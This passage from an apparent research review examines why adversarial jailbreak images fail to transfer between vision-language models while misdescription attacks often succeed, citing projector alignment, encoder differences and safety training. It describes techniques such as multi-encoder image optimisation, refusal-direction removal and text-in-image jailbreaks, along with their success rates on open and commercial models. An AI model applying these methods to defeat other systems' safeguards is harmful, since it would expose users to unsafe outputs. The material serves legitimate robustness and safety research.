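The CKA formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits both the correction and the subtraction of the average vector, and the second omission can raise scores further. Real representations are less spread out than random numbers, so the inflation is probably smaller for them, and the scores near 0.4 show that it did not make every score high. Still, a CKA of 0.99 on 100 inputs is weak evidence by itself, so the case for their explanation has to rest on cosine similarity and on the attacks themselves. They partly acknowledge this, calling both measures heuristics that nobody has shown to be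 sufficient for predicting transfer.

### A changed pixel is still input data

The main objection is that the theorem leaves open which kind of attack an image is. For a VLM as a whole, pixels are the input. If two VLMs compute the same function from pixels and text to answers, a jailbreak image transfers perfectly between them, no matter how different their projectors are.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose an attacker alters a picture so that the first network's representation changes from (2, 5) to (3, 5). The second network converts the same altered picture into (5, −3) instead of (5, −2), and its weights turn that into an output of 3. The networks still use different internal codes, but each network's weights fit its own code, and the attack succeeds on both. Something similar must happen in the ten classifiers, where attacks on the pixels transfer even though they pass through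 internal layers that do not line up.

Having projectors that encode images differently is therefore not enough to stop a jailbreak image from transferring between two VLMs. The VLMs must also respond differently, as whole systems, to that image. They could, because training only makes each projector and backbone work together on inputs like ordinary photographs. A jailbreak image produces vectors unlike anything in the training data, and nothing in training forces two models to treat such vectors alike. The proof doesn't show that the models do respond differently to these unusual inputs, so that has to be tested by experiment.

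Gupta and colleagues treat images as a special case because an adapter-based VLM is a language model with picture vectors added late. The backbone learned most of what it knows from text, which arrives through a tokenizer that cuts it into fixed units. They say their comparison with an implant fits adapter-based models best. The intuition is sensible, but it makes the distinction a matter of degree. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* is firmer and calls alignment "the key mechanism". Its October 2025 version described alignment as one sufficient condition, possibly among others.

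Some altered images do work on new VLMs, which is another difficulty for this view because those images also pass through projectors. Gupta and colleagues list several ways in which these successful attacks differ from the images that Schaeffer's group made. Some meaningfully change the visible content of a picture. Others only make answers more toxic in general, or target one request rather than many. Gupta and colleagues do not know which difference matters most, but they suggest that an image that must override a model's instructions for any request is harder to make, and may therefore depend more on the details of one model.

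That is plausible, but it changes the explanation, because transfer would then depend on what the attacker designs the image to do as well as on how the projector encodes it. The projector would often prevent transfer, but not for every attack.

For misdescription attacks, which alter an image to produce any wrong caption or answer, transfer seems to depend on the vision encoder, which comes before the projector. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of such images on versions of LLaVA with different encoders. The images transferred well between models whose encoders belonged to the same group, such as those based on CLIP, and poorly between groups, even when the models shared a language model. But Schaeffer's jailbreak images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder, so something after the encoder must also block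 their transfer, and the projector remains a good candidate.

Chameleon is harder to explain this way, because it has no such projector and jailbreak images made on it still failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues say the Chameleon models probably also have dissimilar internal vectors for images, but they did not measure this. They list as a limitation that they studied only adapter-based VLMs.

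They also accept that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. The derivation holds for any invertible Q, but the figures of 0.012 and 3 in a billion assume a random rotation. Two real backbones have learned from overlapping text, so the transformation between them may not be random, and an exact transformation may not exist. The figures show how completely an attack can fail between networks that behave identically, but they are not estimates for LLaVA or Qwen-VL. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that transfer can depend on whether a VLM's projector had a separate training stage supports the view better than any of these calculations do, since it concerns actual models.

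### Whether larger models will become more alike

If alignment determines whether attacks on representations transfer, such attacks should become more dangerous as models grow more alike. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data or type of input. Gupta and colleagues infer from this that a single representation-space attack might one day work on many models. Image jailbreaks that fail today could then begin to transfer even if the attacks themselves don't improve.

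The evidence for convergence has since become weaker. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise as networks become wider or deeper, even when the networks are no more similar. They corrected for this by repeatedly scrambling the match between the two models' inputs to measure how high a score chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to agree on local structure, meaning which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are.

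A transferred attack would need much more than agreement about which images are neighbours. Two models could both place a picture of a tabby near other cats and still use completely different vectors for all of them. Even if the models agreed perfectly on every distance, one model's vectors could be rotated relative to the other's, and a rotation is enough to defeat the attack in the simple network. So Gupta and colleagues' prediction could fail even if the strong form of the hypothesis is true.

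Convergence in overall structure would still help an attacker who could observe vectors in both models. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, prove that if the dot product between every pair of concept vectors is the same in two models, a distance-preserving linear map converts one model's vectors for those concepts into the other's. The attacker might estimate this map and use it to translate an attack. Someone who can only send images to a closed model could not do this directly.

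Gideoni and colleagues doubt that vision and language models will converge in this way. They compared a vision model's similarity scores for pairs of pictures with a text model's scores for the matching captions. Two photographs of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions scored only 0.44, because one mentioned red double-decker buses and the other a spire. Over a large set of captioned photographs, the scores from a vision model and a text model differed 3.3 times as much as those from two text models. The researchers argue that greater scale will not remove this gap, because pictures and captions contain different information.

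They compare vision with language, so they do not directly measure whether two VLMs are becoming more alike. Their comparison of vision models with each other is closer to that question. Two sizes of the vision model DINOv3 differed only 1.3 times as much as the two text models did, but DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder differed 10.9 times as much. Part of this larger gap may reflect a difference in the overall level of the two models' scores, which the measure also counts. Even so, two widely used ways of training a vision encoder produced different patterns of similarities, and VLM builders use encoders of both types. Gupta and colleagues leave to future work whether larger VLMs align better and whether attacks then transfer.

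## The view that vision encoders respond to different parts of an image

When two VLMs use different vision encoders, an attack can fail before its effects reach the projector. An attacker who optimises an image against one encoder changes whatever that encoder is most sensitive to. Suppose the first encoder's output for a photograph of a dog depends mostly on the face, while the second's depends more on the outline of the body. A change concentrated on the face will distort the first encoder's vectors but barely alter the second's, so the second VLM answers as it would for the original photograph.

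### How CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 differ

CLIP's developers trained it to match pictures with captions. At each step it receives N pictures and their N captions, turns each into a single vector, and computes a similarity sᵢⱼ between picture i and caption j. The loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where τ controls how strongly the loss separates similar scores. The loss is low only if the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1. A second term does the same for each caption.

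SigLIP removes the competition between captions. It treats every pairing of a picture with a caption as a separate yes-or-no question, with the loss

−log σ( zᵢⱼ (t·sᵢⱼ + b) )

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and t and b are learned during training. Both losses train an encoder to pick up whatever helps identify a caption. A dog usually helps more than the texture of the grass behind it, because captions are more likely to mention the dog.

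DINOv2's training uses no captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student must also predict the teacher's output for patches that only the teacher sees. This training rewards information about shape, texture and position that no caption would include, but it does little to teach the network to read. That is consistent with the DINOv2-based Prismatic model's poor score on reading text in pictures.

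The encoders also divide pictures differently. The version of CLIP in LLaVA v1.5, ViT-L/14, produces the 576 patches described earlier. A smaller version, ViT-B/16, divides a 224-pixel square into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A widely used SigLIP model divides a 384-pixel square into 729 patches. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches but accepts squares of various sizes. Two encoders can therefore receive the same altered image as different grids of pixels. Resizing can blur a fine alteration and spread it across the borders between patches.

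### Comparing what the encoders weight

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, measured how far vision encoders respond to the same parts of an image. They study encoder-based attacks, in which the attacker has a vision encoder but no complete VLM. The attacker alters an image until the encoder's output is far from the original output, then gives the image to a VLM, hoping for a wrong answer. For this to work, the alteration must change the output of the target VLM's own encoder, and that change must alter what the language backbone writes.

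For each model, Zhang and colleagues mapped the importance of every patch, then compared the maps using two measures. The first is the number of patches in the top 20% of both maps, divided by the number in the top 20% of at least one. Two random sets would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, so the value expected by chance is 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11. The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if two maps rank the patches in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

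| Maps compared | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and a caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

An overlap of 0.156 means that about 27% of SigLIP's top patches are also among CLIP's, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The smaller CLIP model's top patches overlap with SigLIP's slightly less than chance would predict. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence that encoders respond to different parts of an image.

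The third row compares LLaVA's map with that of its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Everything LLaVA gets from a picture has passed through this encoder, yet the two maps agree no better than random ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patches an encoder emphasises are often not the ones the full model uses to write its answer. They may well be right, since CLIP learned to summarise a picture in one vector, whereas LLaVA works from the separate patch vectors and can draw on any of them. But if an encoder's map doesn't predict which of its patches LLaVA will use, disagreement between two encoders' maps may not help much in predicting whether an attack will transfer.

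The caption-based map agrees best with LLaVA. It scores each patch by how much that patch contributes to CLIP's match between the picture and a written description. Zhang and colleagues checked this map by covering patches and counting how many important words disappeared from a VLM's caption. Covering the map's highest-ranked patches removed more of these words than covering the same number of patches at random. Since this map also comes from a CLIP model, CLIP evidently responds to the regions that LLaVA relies on. The models may therefore be more similar than their attention maps suggest.

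Zhang and colleagues found that VT-Attack, an earlier encoder-based method, altered only 41% of the patches most relevant to the caption and often changed the background instead. In their example pictures, older attacks shifted the caption-based map from the encoder they were made with but had little effect on the map from a different CLIP encoder. The view predicts this difference between the maps, but this evidence comes from only a few pictures.

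Their attack concentrates the changes on the regions that a caption describes. Compared with spreading the same total change evenly, this raised the success rate from 48.8% to 55.4% on LLaVA, from 31.2% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 35.4% to 41.2% on InternVL3. The attack was built with CLIP ViT-L/14, which matches LLaVA's encoder, so LLaVA should have gained least if concentration helped mainly by overcoming differences between encoders. But it gained 6.6 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for Qwen2.5-VL and 5.8 for InternVL3. Damaging the regions that a caption describes seems to help whichever encoder a model has.

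### Swapping the attacker's encoder

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues kept LLaVA as the target and changed the encoder used to make the attack images. The table gives the attack success rates of their method and of Attack-Bard, a method from 2023.

| Encoder used to make the images | Zhang and colleagues' attack | Attack-Bard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own) | 55.4% | 38.4% |
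| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 21.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | 16.4% |

The matching encoder works best, and DINOv2, which was trained without captions, works worst. This is much better evidence than the maps because it measures the effect on LLaVA's answers. It also agrees with the 2026 tests of LLaVA versions with different encoders, in which misdescription attacks transferred well only within an encoder family.

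The swap changes network size as well as the training objective, however, because the DINOv2 model and CLIP ViT-B/16 are both smaller than CLIP ViT-L/14. The order of SigLIP and the smaller CLIP model also depends on the attack, so the results do not support a fine ranking by family. Even a perfect VLM would score above zero if the judge sometimes rejected a fair caption. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for unaltered pictures in this test, so it is hard to know how much of DINOv2's 16 to 20% comes from the attack.

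A matching encoder also doesn't guarantee the same result. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open VLM, both use CLIP ViT-L/14. The attack succeeded 55.4% of the time on LLaVA and 99.8% on OpenFlamingo, while four models with other encoders ranged from 33.2% to 41.2%. Part of the gap may come from image size, since LLaVA v1.5 uses a version of the encoder adapted to larger pictures. OpenFlamingo is also a weak model that misclassified 54% of small, unaltered test pictures. Either way, processing after the encoder matters even when the attacker only wants a wrong description.

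### The evidence from CroPA

Other results compare complete VLMs. CroPA, a 2024 attack by Luo and colleagues, alters an image so that a VLM gives the attacker's chosen reply, such as "unknown", whatever the user asks. In *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), Mittal, Pandey and colleagues repeated the original experiments and added tests of transfer between models. They observed that transfer was notably better between models with similar vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and varied drastically between other models.

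They give no rates for that observation. They thought it unfair to compare targeted success across such different designs, so their reported transfer rates count any failure to give the correct answer as a successful attack. CroPA gave the following results under this easier rule.

| Model used to make the images | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | n/a | 51% | 30% | 14% |
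| InstructBLIP | 23% | n/a | 13% | 6% |
| OpenFlamingo | 3% | 3% | 4% | n/a |

The highest figure is for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the pair that Mittal and colleagues single out. But these models have more in common than their encoder. InstructBLIP's developers built it from BLIP-2, and the two share an unusual network that connects the encoder to the language model. Encoder similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why the rate falls from 51% to 23% when the source and target models are swapped.

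The two studies disagree about which models share an encoder. Mittal and colleagues say BLIP-2 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, whereas Zhang and colleagues list EVA-CLIP, a related but separately trained encoder. If Zhang and colleagues are right, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are the only two models in the table that share CLIP ViT-L/14, and transfer from OpenFlamingo to LLaVA was 4%.

Mittal and colleagues then added a term to the attack that acts on the encoder's internal vectors. They expected this to help mainly between models with similar encoders. For images made on BLIP-2, the success rate rose from 51% to 69% on InstructBLIP, from 30% to 53% on LLaVA, and from 14% to 23% on OpenFlamingo. Every pair improved, though images made on OpenFlamingo still succeeded only about 10% of the time. Attacks that also target the encoder therefore transfer better than those that target only the final answer, and they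 transfer best between related models.

The scoring rule may explain much of the success. Mittal and colleagues reprint the original CroPA study's transfer results of 8% from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP and 6% in the other direction. They do not say whether those figures count only exact matches to the attacker's text. If so, most of the 51% would be wrong answers that were not what the attacker wanted.

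### Why a shared encoder might help only one kind of attack

Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same frozen encoder. A plausible explanation for the apparent conflict with the misdescription results is that an attacker can cause a wrong description by fooling the encoder alone, but a jailbreak also has to steer the language model. The image can affect the language model only through the projector.

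Suppose an attacker alters a picture x of a dog by a small amount δ, so that the encoder's output is close to its output for a real picture x′ of a teapot:

V(x + δ) ≈ V(x′)

Any VLM that uses this encoder then gives nearly the same answer to both pictures:

LM( [ F(V(x + δ)) ; embed(u) ] ) ≈ LM( [ F(V(x′)) ; embed(u) ] )

This holds for any projector F and backbone LM that do not greatly magnify the small remaining difference. The attacker does not need to know anything about either part. Two projectors may encode a teapot quite differently, as Gupta and colleagues found for ordinary photographs, but each backbone has learned to interpret its own projector's output, so both VLMs will identify a teapot.

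No ordinary photograph makes a range of models stop refusing harmful requests, so a jailbreak image has no x′ to imitate whose meaning is the same across projectors. The image has to work through unusual vectors, which may lose their effect in a second VLM's projector even when the encoder is the same.

This account fits the main results, but none of these studies tests it directly, and CroPA is hard to explain with it. Replying "unknown" to every question is closer to following an instruction than to describing a picture, so it should depend on the projector as a jailbreak does. Yet Mittal and colleagues say that a shared type of encoder helped it transfer. The real reason may be that their two models also had similar connecting networks. BLIP-2 also never produced the fixed sentence that Bailey and colleagues tried to transfer to it from LLaVA. Targeted CroPA results for VLMs that share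 only an encoder would be more informative than either of these findings.

The distinction also holds only if no recognisable content gets many models to comply. If some picture did, attackers could imitate its vectors as they can the teapot's, and a shared encoder would help a jailbreak transfer too.

### How far misdescription reaches commercial models

For several years, attackers have been able to make some commercial models misread pictures. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues used open models such as CLIP to alter pictures, then refined them using the target model's replies. The same year, Dong and colleagues tested Google's Bard with pictures altered using several encoders at once, a method listed as Attack-Bard in the earlier table.

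Zhang and colleagues retested it on newer models, alongside VT-Attack and their own method. For these tests, they made each picture using three CLIP encoders together and varied the input during the search so that the result would depend less on any one encoder.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-Bard | 45.7% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| VT-Attack | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
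| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4, the most recent of the three, was no harder to mislead than GPT-4o. A method from 2023 still worked on it about half the time.

These rates are high, but the rule was lenient because the attacker did not have to produce any particular error. An AI judge compared the original picture with the commercial model's description of the altered one. The attack succeeded if the judge decided that the description could not reasonably apply to the original, though leaving things out did not count as an error. Zhang and colleagues compared four candidate judges on 100 examples and found that pairs of them agreed between 84% and 98% of the time. They do not claim to have checked the judges against people on a large scale.

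A separate test on small pictures of animals and vehicles has a clearer baseline because the model must choose one of ten labels. GPT-4o made errors on 2.2% of the unaltered pictures and 32.0% of the altered ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose from 8.0% to 31.8%. Misdescription attacks therefore transfer to commercial models, even if the rates for open-ended captions overstate the effect somewhat.

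The number of encoders mattered greatly. When Zhang and colleagues used only one, their attack succeeded on 16.6% of captions from GPT-4o and 12.4% from Gemini. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the GPT-4o figure to 8.4%. Three encoders and the varied input together raised it to 80.0%. By contrast, optimising a jailbreak image on eight complete VLMs instead of one did not improve its transfer to a ninth. This contrast is the best evidence that the two kinds of attack succeed or fail for different reasons. It doesn't prove that the encoder explains the difference, because OpenAI and Google do not disclose which encoders GPT-4o and Gemini use.

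A wrong description can itself be harmful. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose between four diagnoses. They report that the attack succeeded 61% of the time. In one case, the model confidently changed its diagnosis from lung opacity to COVID-19. The researchers do not say how often GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed the unaltered X-rays, so the attack may have caused fewer errors than the 61% figure suggests. A wrong diagnosis is a safety problem for a hospital, but this result does not show that a transferred image can overcome safety training, because the model was still trying to answer an acceptable request.

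### Changing only the goal

Studies of the two kinds of attack differ in much more than the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues made changes too slight to notice, optimized them against encoders alone, and counted any wrong caption as a success. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed every pixel to take any value, optimized their images against complete VLMs, and required a harmful and useful answer. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap in transfer.

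Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, come closer to isolating the effect of the attack's goal. They attacked four open VLMs through each model's own encoder, with the same limit on how far any pixel could change. In one condition they sought any wrong description, and in the other they sought the description of a second picture, chosen at random from the same large collection. They used a small language model to compare the descriptions and determine whether the attack had worked. The table gives the results at the tightest of three pixel limits.

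| Model | Any wrong description | The chosen wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 (2B) | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM (7B) | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

With looser limits, the targeted attack's success rate rose to 25.0% on Qwen2.5-VL but stayed at about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. A judge that too readily calls two descriptions different would widen the gap between the two columns, because that error counts as a success in the first and a failure in the second. Such errors are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

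Zini and colleagues had full access to the encoders and did not test transfer or jailbreaks, but their results suggest an alternative to the projector explanation. Both goals involve describing a picture, and both attacks act through the encoder, yet the more exact goal is far harder to reach. A jailbreak also has an exact goal, so it might fail to transfer because a second model has to respond in one specific way, whichever component causes the failure. Jailbreak images work reliably on their source models, so an exact goal is not an obstacle there, but it could become one when the attacker has to rely on a rough match between models.

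An experiment could separate these possibilities by testing transfer for several goals on the same VLMs. The Prismatic suite would be suitable because many of its models share only an encoder or only a language backbone. On each source model, researchers would make one set of images to cause any wrong description, another to cause a chosen wrong description, and a third to obtain compliance with harmful requests. They would use the same search through the complete model and the same limit on pixel changes for each set. A fourth set, made to produce a fixed harmless sentence, would show whether steering a model is hard to transfer even without a refusal to overcome.

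The researchers would also need to compare each result with the target's behaviour on unaltered pictures, and to use only images that worked about equally well on their source models. If the projector explanation is right, both kinds of misdescription should transfer between models that share an encoder, while the fixed sentence and the jailbreak should not. If transfer fails because the goal is too exact, the chosen misdescription should also fail to transfer. All four might transfer under a tight limit on pixel changes, in which case the freedom earlier searches had to change pixels would explain their failures better than the goal does.

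## The view that safety training in the target model blocks the attack

Unlike a misdescription attack, a jailbreak image has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Each model may learn to refuse in its own way, so an image that overcomes one model's refusals might not work on another model.

Researchers know something about how refusal works inside a language model. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the internal vectors that open models produce for harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting one average from the other gives a refusal direction:

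r = mean( h | harmful request ) − mean( h | harmless request )

Here h is the model's vector at a chosen layer. Removing the part of h that lies along r largely stops the model from refusing, and adding r makes it refuse even harmless requests. Rando and colleagues removed this direction in the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, which raised the share of harmful answers from 2.5% to 81.3%. None of their images or text suffixes raised it as much.

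An optimised image might suppress the same direction through the input alone. An image that does this in model A may still fail on model B, because B's developers used different examples and training methods, so B's refusals may depend on a different direction. The image could change B's vectors greatly without affecting that direction, and B would refuse as usual. The view also explains why misdescription attacks transfer better, since a request to describe a picture doesn't trigger a refusal.

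If safety training in the target model blocks the attack, images should transfer more easily to models that were not trained to refuse. Safety-trained source models might also take longer to jailbreak.

### Models with and without safety training

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both predictions. The language backbones of their source models ranged from base Llama 2, which was trained only to continue text, to Llama 2 Chat, which was further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both predictions failed, because safety training of the backbone affected neither transfer nor the number of steps needed to jailbreak the source model, which was always under 500.

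The transfer result is the more serious problem for this view. If the target's refusals were the main obstacle, transferred images should have had some success on targets that seldom refused. Those targets were not already giving harmful answers every time, so a transferred image could still have raised their scores. One Vicuna-based VLM scored about 30% for harmful and useful answers without an attack and about 87.5% with an image made using that same model.

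The step counts suggest that safety training of the backbone gives little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because an image that quickly overcomes one model's refusals could still fail against another's.

The two groups of models may also have differed less than their labels suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues list Vicuna as having no safety training, but Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that the 7-billion-parameter version answered only 3.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which presumably included refusals. Safety-trained backbones also lose some of that safety training when builders turn them into VLMs.

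### How building a VLM weakens the backbone's refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, combined Llama 2 Chat with a CLIP encoder and trained the combined model on LLaVA's harmless questions and instructions about pictures. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions before and after this training, and GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0% to 18.8%. Training on two ordinary text-only datasets raised the rate to 16.1% and 12.1%, so the loss of safety does not depend on pictures.

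Zong and colleagues used text alone to compare finished VLMs with the language models inside them. The table gives the share of 200 unsafe questions that each model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Language model | VLM built on it | Language model alone | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | LLaVA v1.5 7B | 9.5% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaVA v1.5 13B | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% | 16.5% |

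An automatic classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful. When Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the models, the rate for the smaller LLaVA fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%. The Prismatic models share this training data, so they probably lost some of their refusals too.

The loss of safety can be much larger on harder tests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the text and pictures used to turn Llama 2 Chat into a VLM. The average attack success rate on two sets of harmful text prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 68% to 19.6%. It seems to have become more willing to answer in general, rather than to have forgotten particular rules.

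Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loss. Their comparison therefore cannot show how intact safety training affects transfer, because the backbones that had received such training may have kept only part of it. But the loss also makes the targets' refusals a less likely cause of the failures. If most of these VLMs had weak refusals and the images still failed to jailbreak them, the failures must have had another cause.

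### Training the complete model to refuse

Developers can restore refusals by training the finished VLM on harmful requests paired with images. Schaeffer and colleagues don't list any such training for the Prismatic models, so their experiments don't test how it affects transfer.

Safety training has a large effect on simpler attacks. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on about 3,000 examples that paired pictures with safe answers or refusals, along with some ordinary data. When harmful instructions came with a harmless picture, the share that LLaVA answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. Safety training on text alone lowered it only to 85.1%.

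Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast on Tulu 2, a language model with the same architecture as Llama 2. After they turned it into a VLM, attacks involving pictures succeeded 95.4% of the time. Training on people's preferences for safer text answers lowered the success rate only to 90.8%, while similar training that included pictures lowered it to 14.0%.

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes that adding a picture makes a VLM less safe by shifting its internal vectors away from those it produces for text alone, which its backbone learned to refuse on. Adjusting the vectors while the model runs recovers much of the lost safety without retraining. This suggests that the backbone still has some ability to refuse but often fails to use it when a picture is present.

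Safety training with pictures can also stop an image attack that works on several models. FigStep, one of the attacks Zong and colleagues tested, puts a harmful request in a picture as text. It needs no source model, because any VLM that can read the text receives the same request. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against both sizes of LLaVA and against MiniGPT-v2. After safety training with pictures, the success rate fell to between 0% and 2%.

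Safety training in the target model can stop an attack if the attack's meaning reaches the model intact. Optimised jailbreak images usually fail on new models even without this training, which suggests that their meaning does not reach those models intact.

The training also does not make a VLM immune to optimised images. Zong and colleagues report that attackers with access to the weights could still make the retrained models more harmful, though the models remained safer than the originals. In these experiments, the researchers attacked each model directly. To find out how such training affects transfer, researchers would have to make images on one VLM and test them on two versions of another that differ only in whether they had the training.

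### A text-trained defence that also resisted images

Rando and colleagues tested a different kind of protection on Chameleon, called Circuit Breakers (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2024). It retrains a model so that the internal vectors that normally lead to harmful text no longer do. The training used only text. Rando and colleagues then made new attacks directly against the protected model, with the following results.

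| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Original model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Token-based image | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Free-form image | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Text suffix | 63.8% | 10.0% |

The defence worked even better against image attacks than against text attacks, although its training resembled the text attacks. These tests also used the smooth approximation, which favours image attacks.

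Some of this protection came from Circuit Breakers often making Chameleon produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues did not count answers full of special characters as successful attacks. With the token-based images, the protected model refused 66.2% of the requests, and the other third of its answers were neither refusals nor successful jailbreaks. A garbled answer is useless to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence than a refusal that the model recognised the request as harmful.

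Still, the result suggests that images and text reach harmful output through some of the same internal states, since a defence trained on one kind of attack would otherwise be unlikely to stop the other. These shared states seem to come after the refusal mechanism, or at least to be separate from it. When Rando and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the protected model, harmful answers rose to only 5.0%, compared with 81.3% in the original model.

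If images and text converge on shared states inside a model, a jailbreak image is probably specific to its source model because of the earlier processing that maps the image to those states. This favours explanations based on how models encode images over the view that each model refuses differently. But the evidence comes from one early-fusion model, in which images and text may have more in common than they do in an adapter-based VLM.

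The architecture may also explain why text-only training helped here but did little in Zong and Lee's experiments. Another likely reason is that the methods train different things. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to recognise a harmful request and refuse it, which can fail if a picture changes the model's internal representation of the request. Circuit Breakers acts on the vectors that produce the harmful answer, regardless of how the request arrived. A direct comparison would require testing both methods on the same VLM.

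### Whether models refuse in similar ways

The view also assumes that refusal differs enough between models to stop a jailbreak from transferring. The best evidence on this comes from text jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, an early version of their work on shared representations.

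They measured how similar the models were with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal vectors were closest to it in a given model. With G and G′ as the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models,

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

This measure is the share of neighbouring pairs found in either model that appear in both. Like CKA, it ignores rotations, but that matters less for text attacks. Using the harmless prompts also keeps the models' refusals from affecting the measure.

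Similar models tended to have the same weaknesses. Angell and colleagues checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The predictions were never poor for highly similar pairs of models, although they were also good for some dissimilar pairs.

They then made three source models more like their targets by training them to imitate the targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The source models never saw how the targets responded to harmful requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source became more successful on the target. If the details of each model's refusals decided whether a jailbreak transferred, imitating harmless answers should have made little difference.

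This is less certain because Angell and colleagues also trained the source models on 5,120 of the models' own refusals, to preserve their safety training. That may have made the source models harder to jailbreak, so that only stronger jailbreaks worked on them, and those would probably have transferred better anyway. A control model trained only on the refusals would show how much this training affected transfer.

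Research on refusal directions offers a more direct comparison, but so far mainly within single models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) computed the direction separately from requests in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English direction brought compliance close to 100% in all four languages. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no measurable effect, even on requests in those languages, in which the model had learned little from safety training. A model can therefore use one refusal direction for several languages, but researchers cannot recover it from inputs that the model rarely refuses.

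Images may present the same problem. Rando and colleagues could not find a refusal direction in Chameleon from image inputs. In the newer Qwen3-VL-32B, harmful images do activate the refusal direction, but less than harmful text does, according to *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026).

None of these studies compares refusal directions in two independently trained VLMs. Even if such a comparison found large differences, it would not show why an image fails to transfer. The target could refuse by a different mechanism, or its projector could turn the image into vectors that never affect the target's refusal mechanism.

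### Refusals and filters in commercial products

It is even harder to tell why an image failed against a commercial product, because developers can place filters around the model, usually separate classifiers that check the user's input or the model's answer. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because an attacker can imitate a model closely enough to find ways around the safeguards in its weights.

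A jailbreak image can fail on a product with filters for at least three reasons. The image may have had no effect on the model, it may have made the model more likely to comply but not enough to overcome its refusals, or the model may have complied and a filter blocked the answer. These can all look the same to a user, but only the second would support the view that safety training stops transfer.

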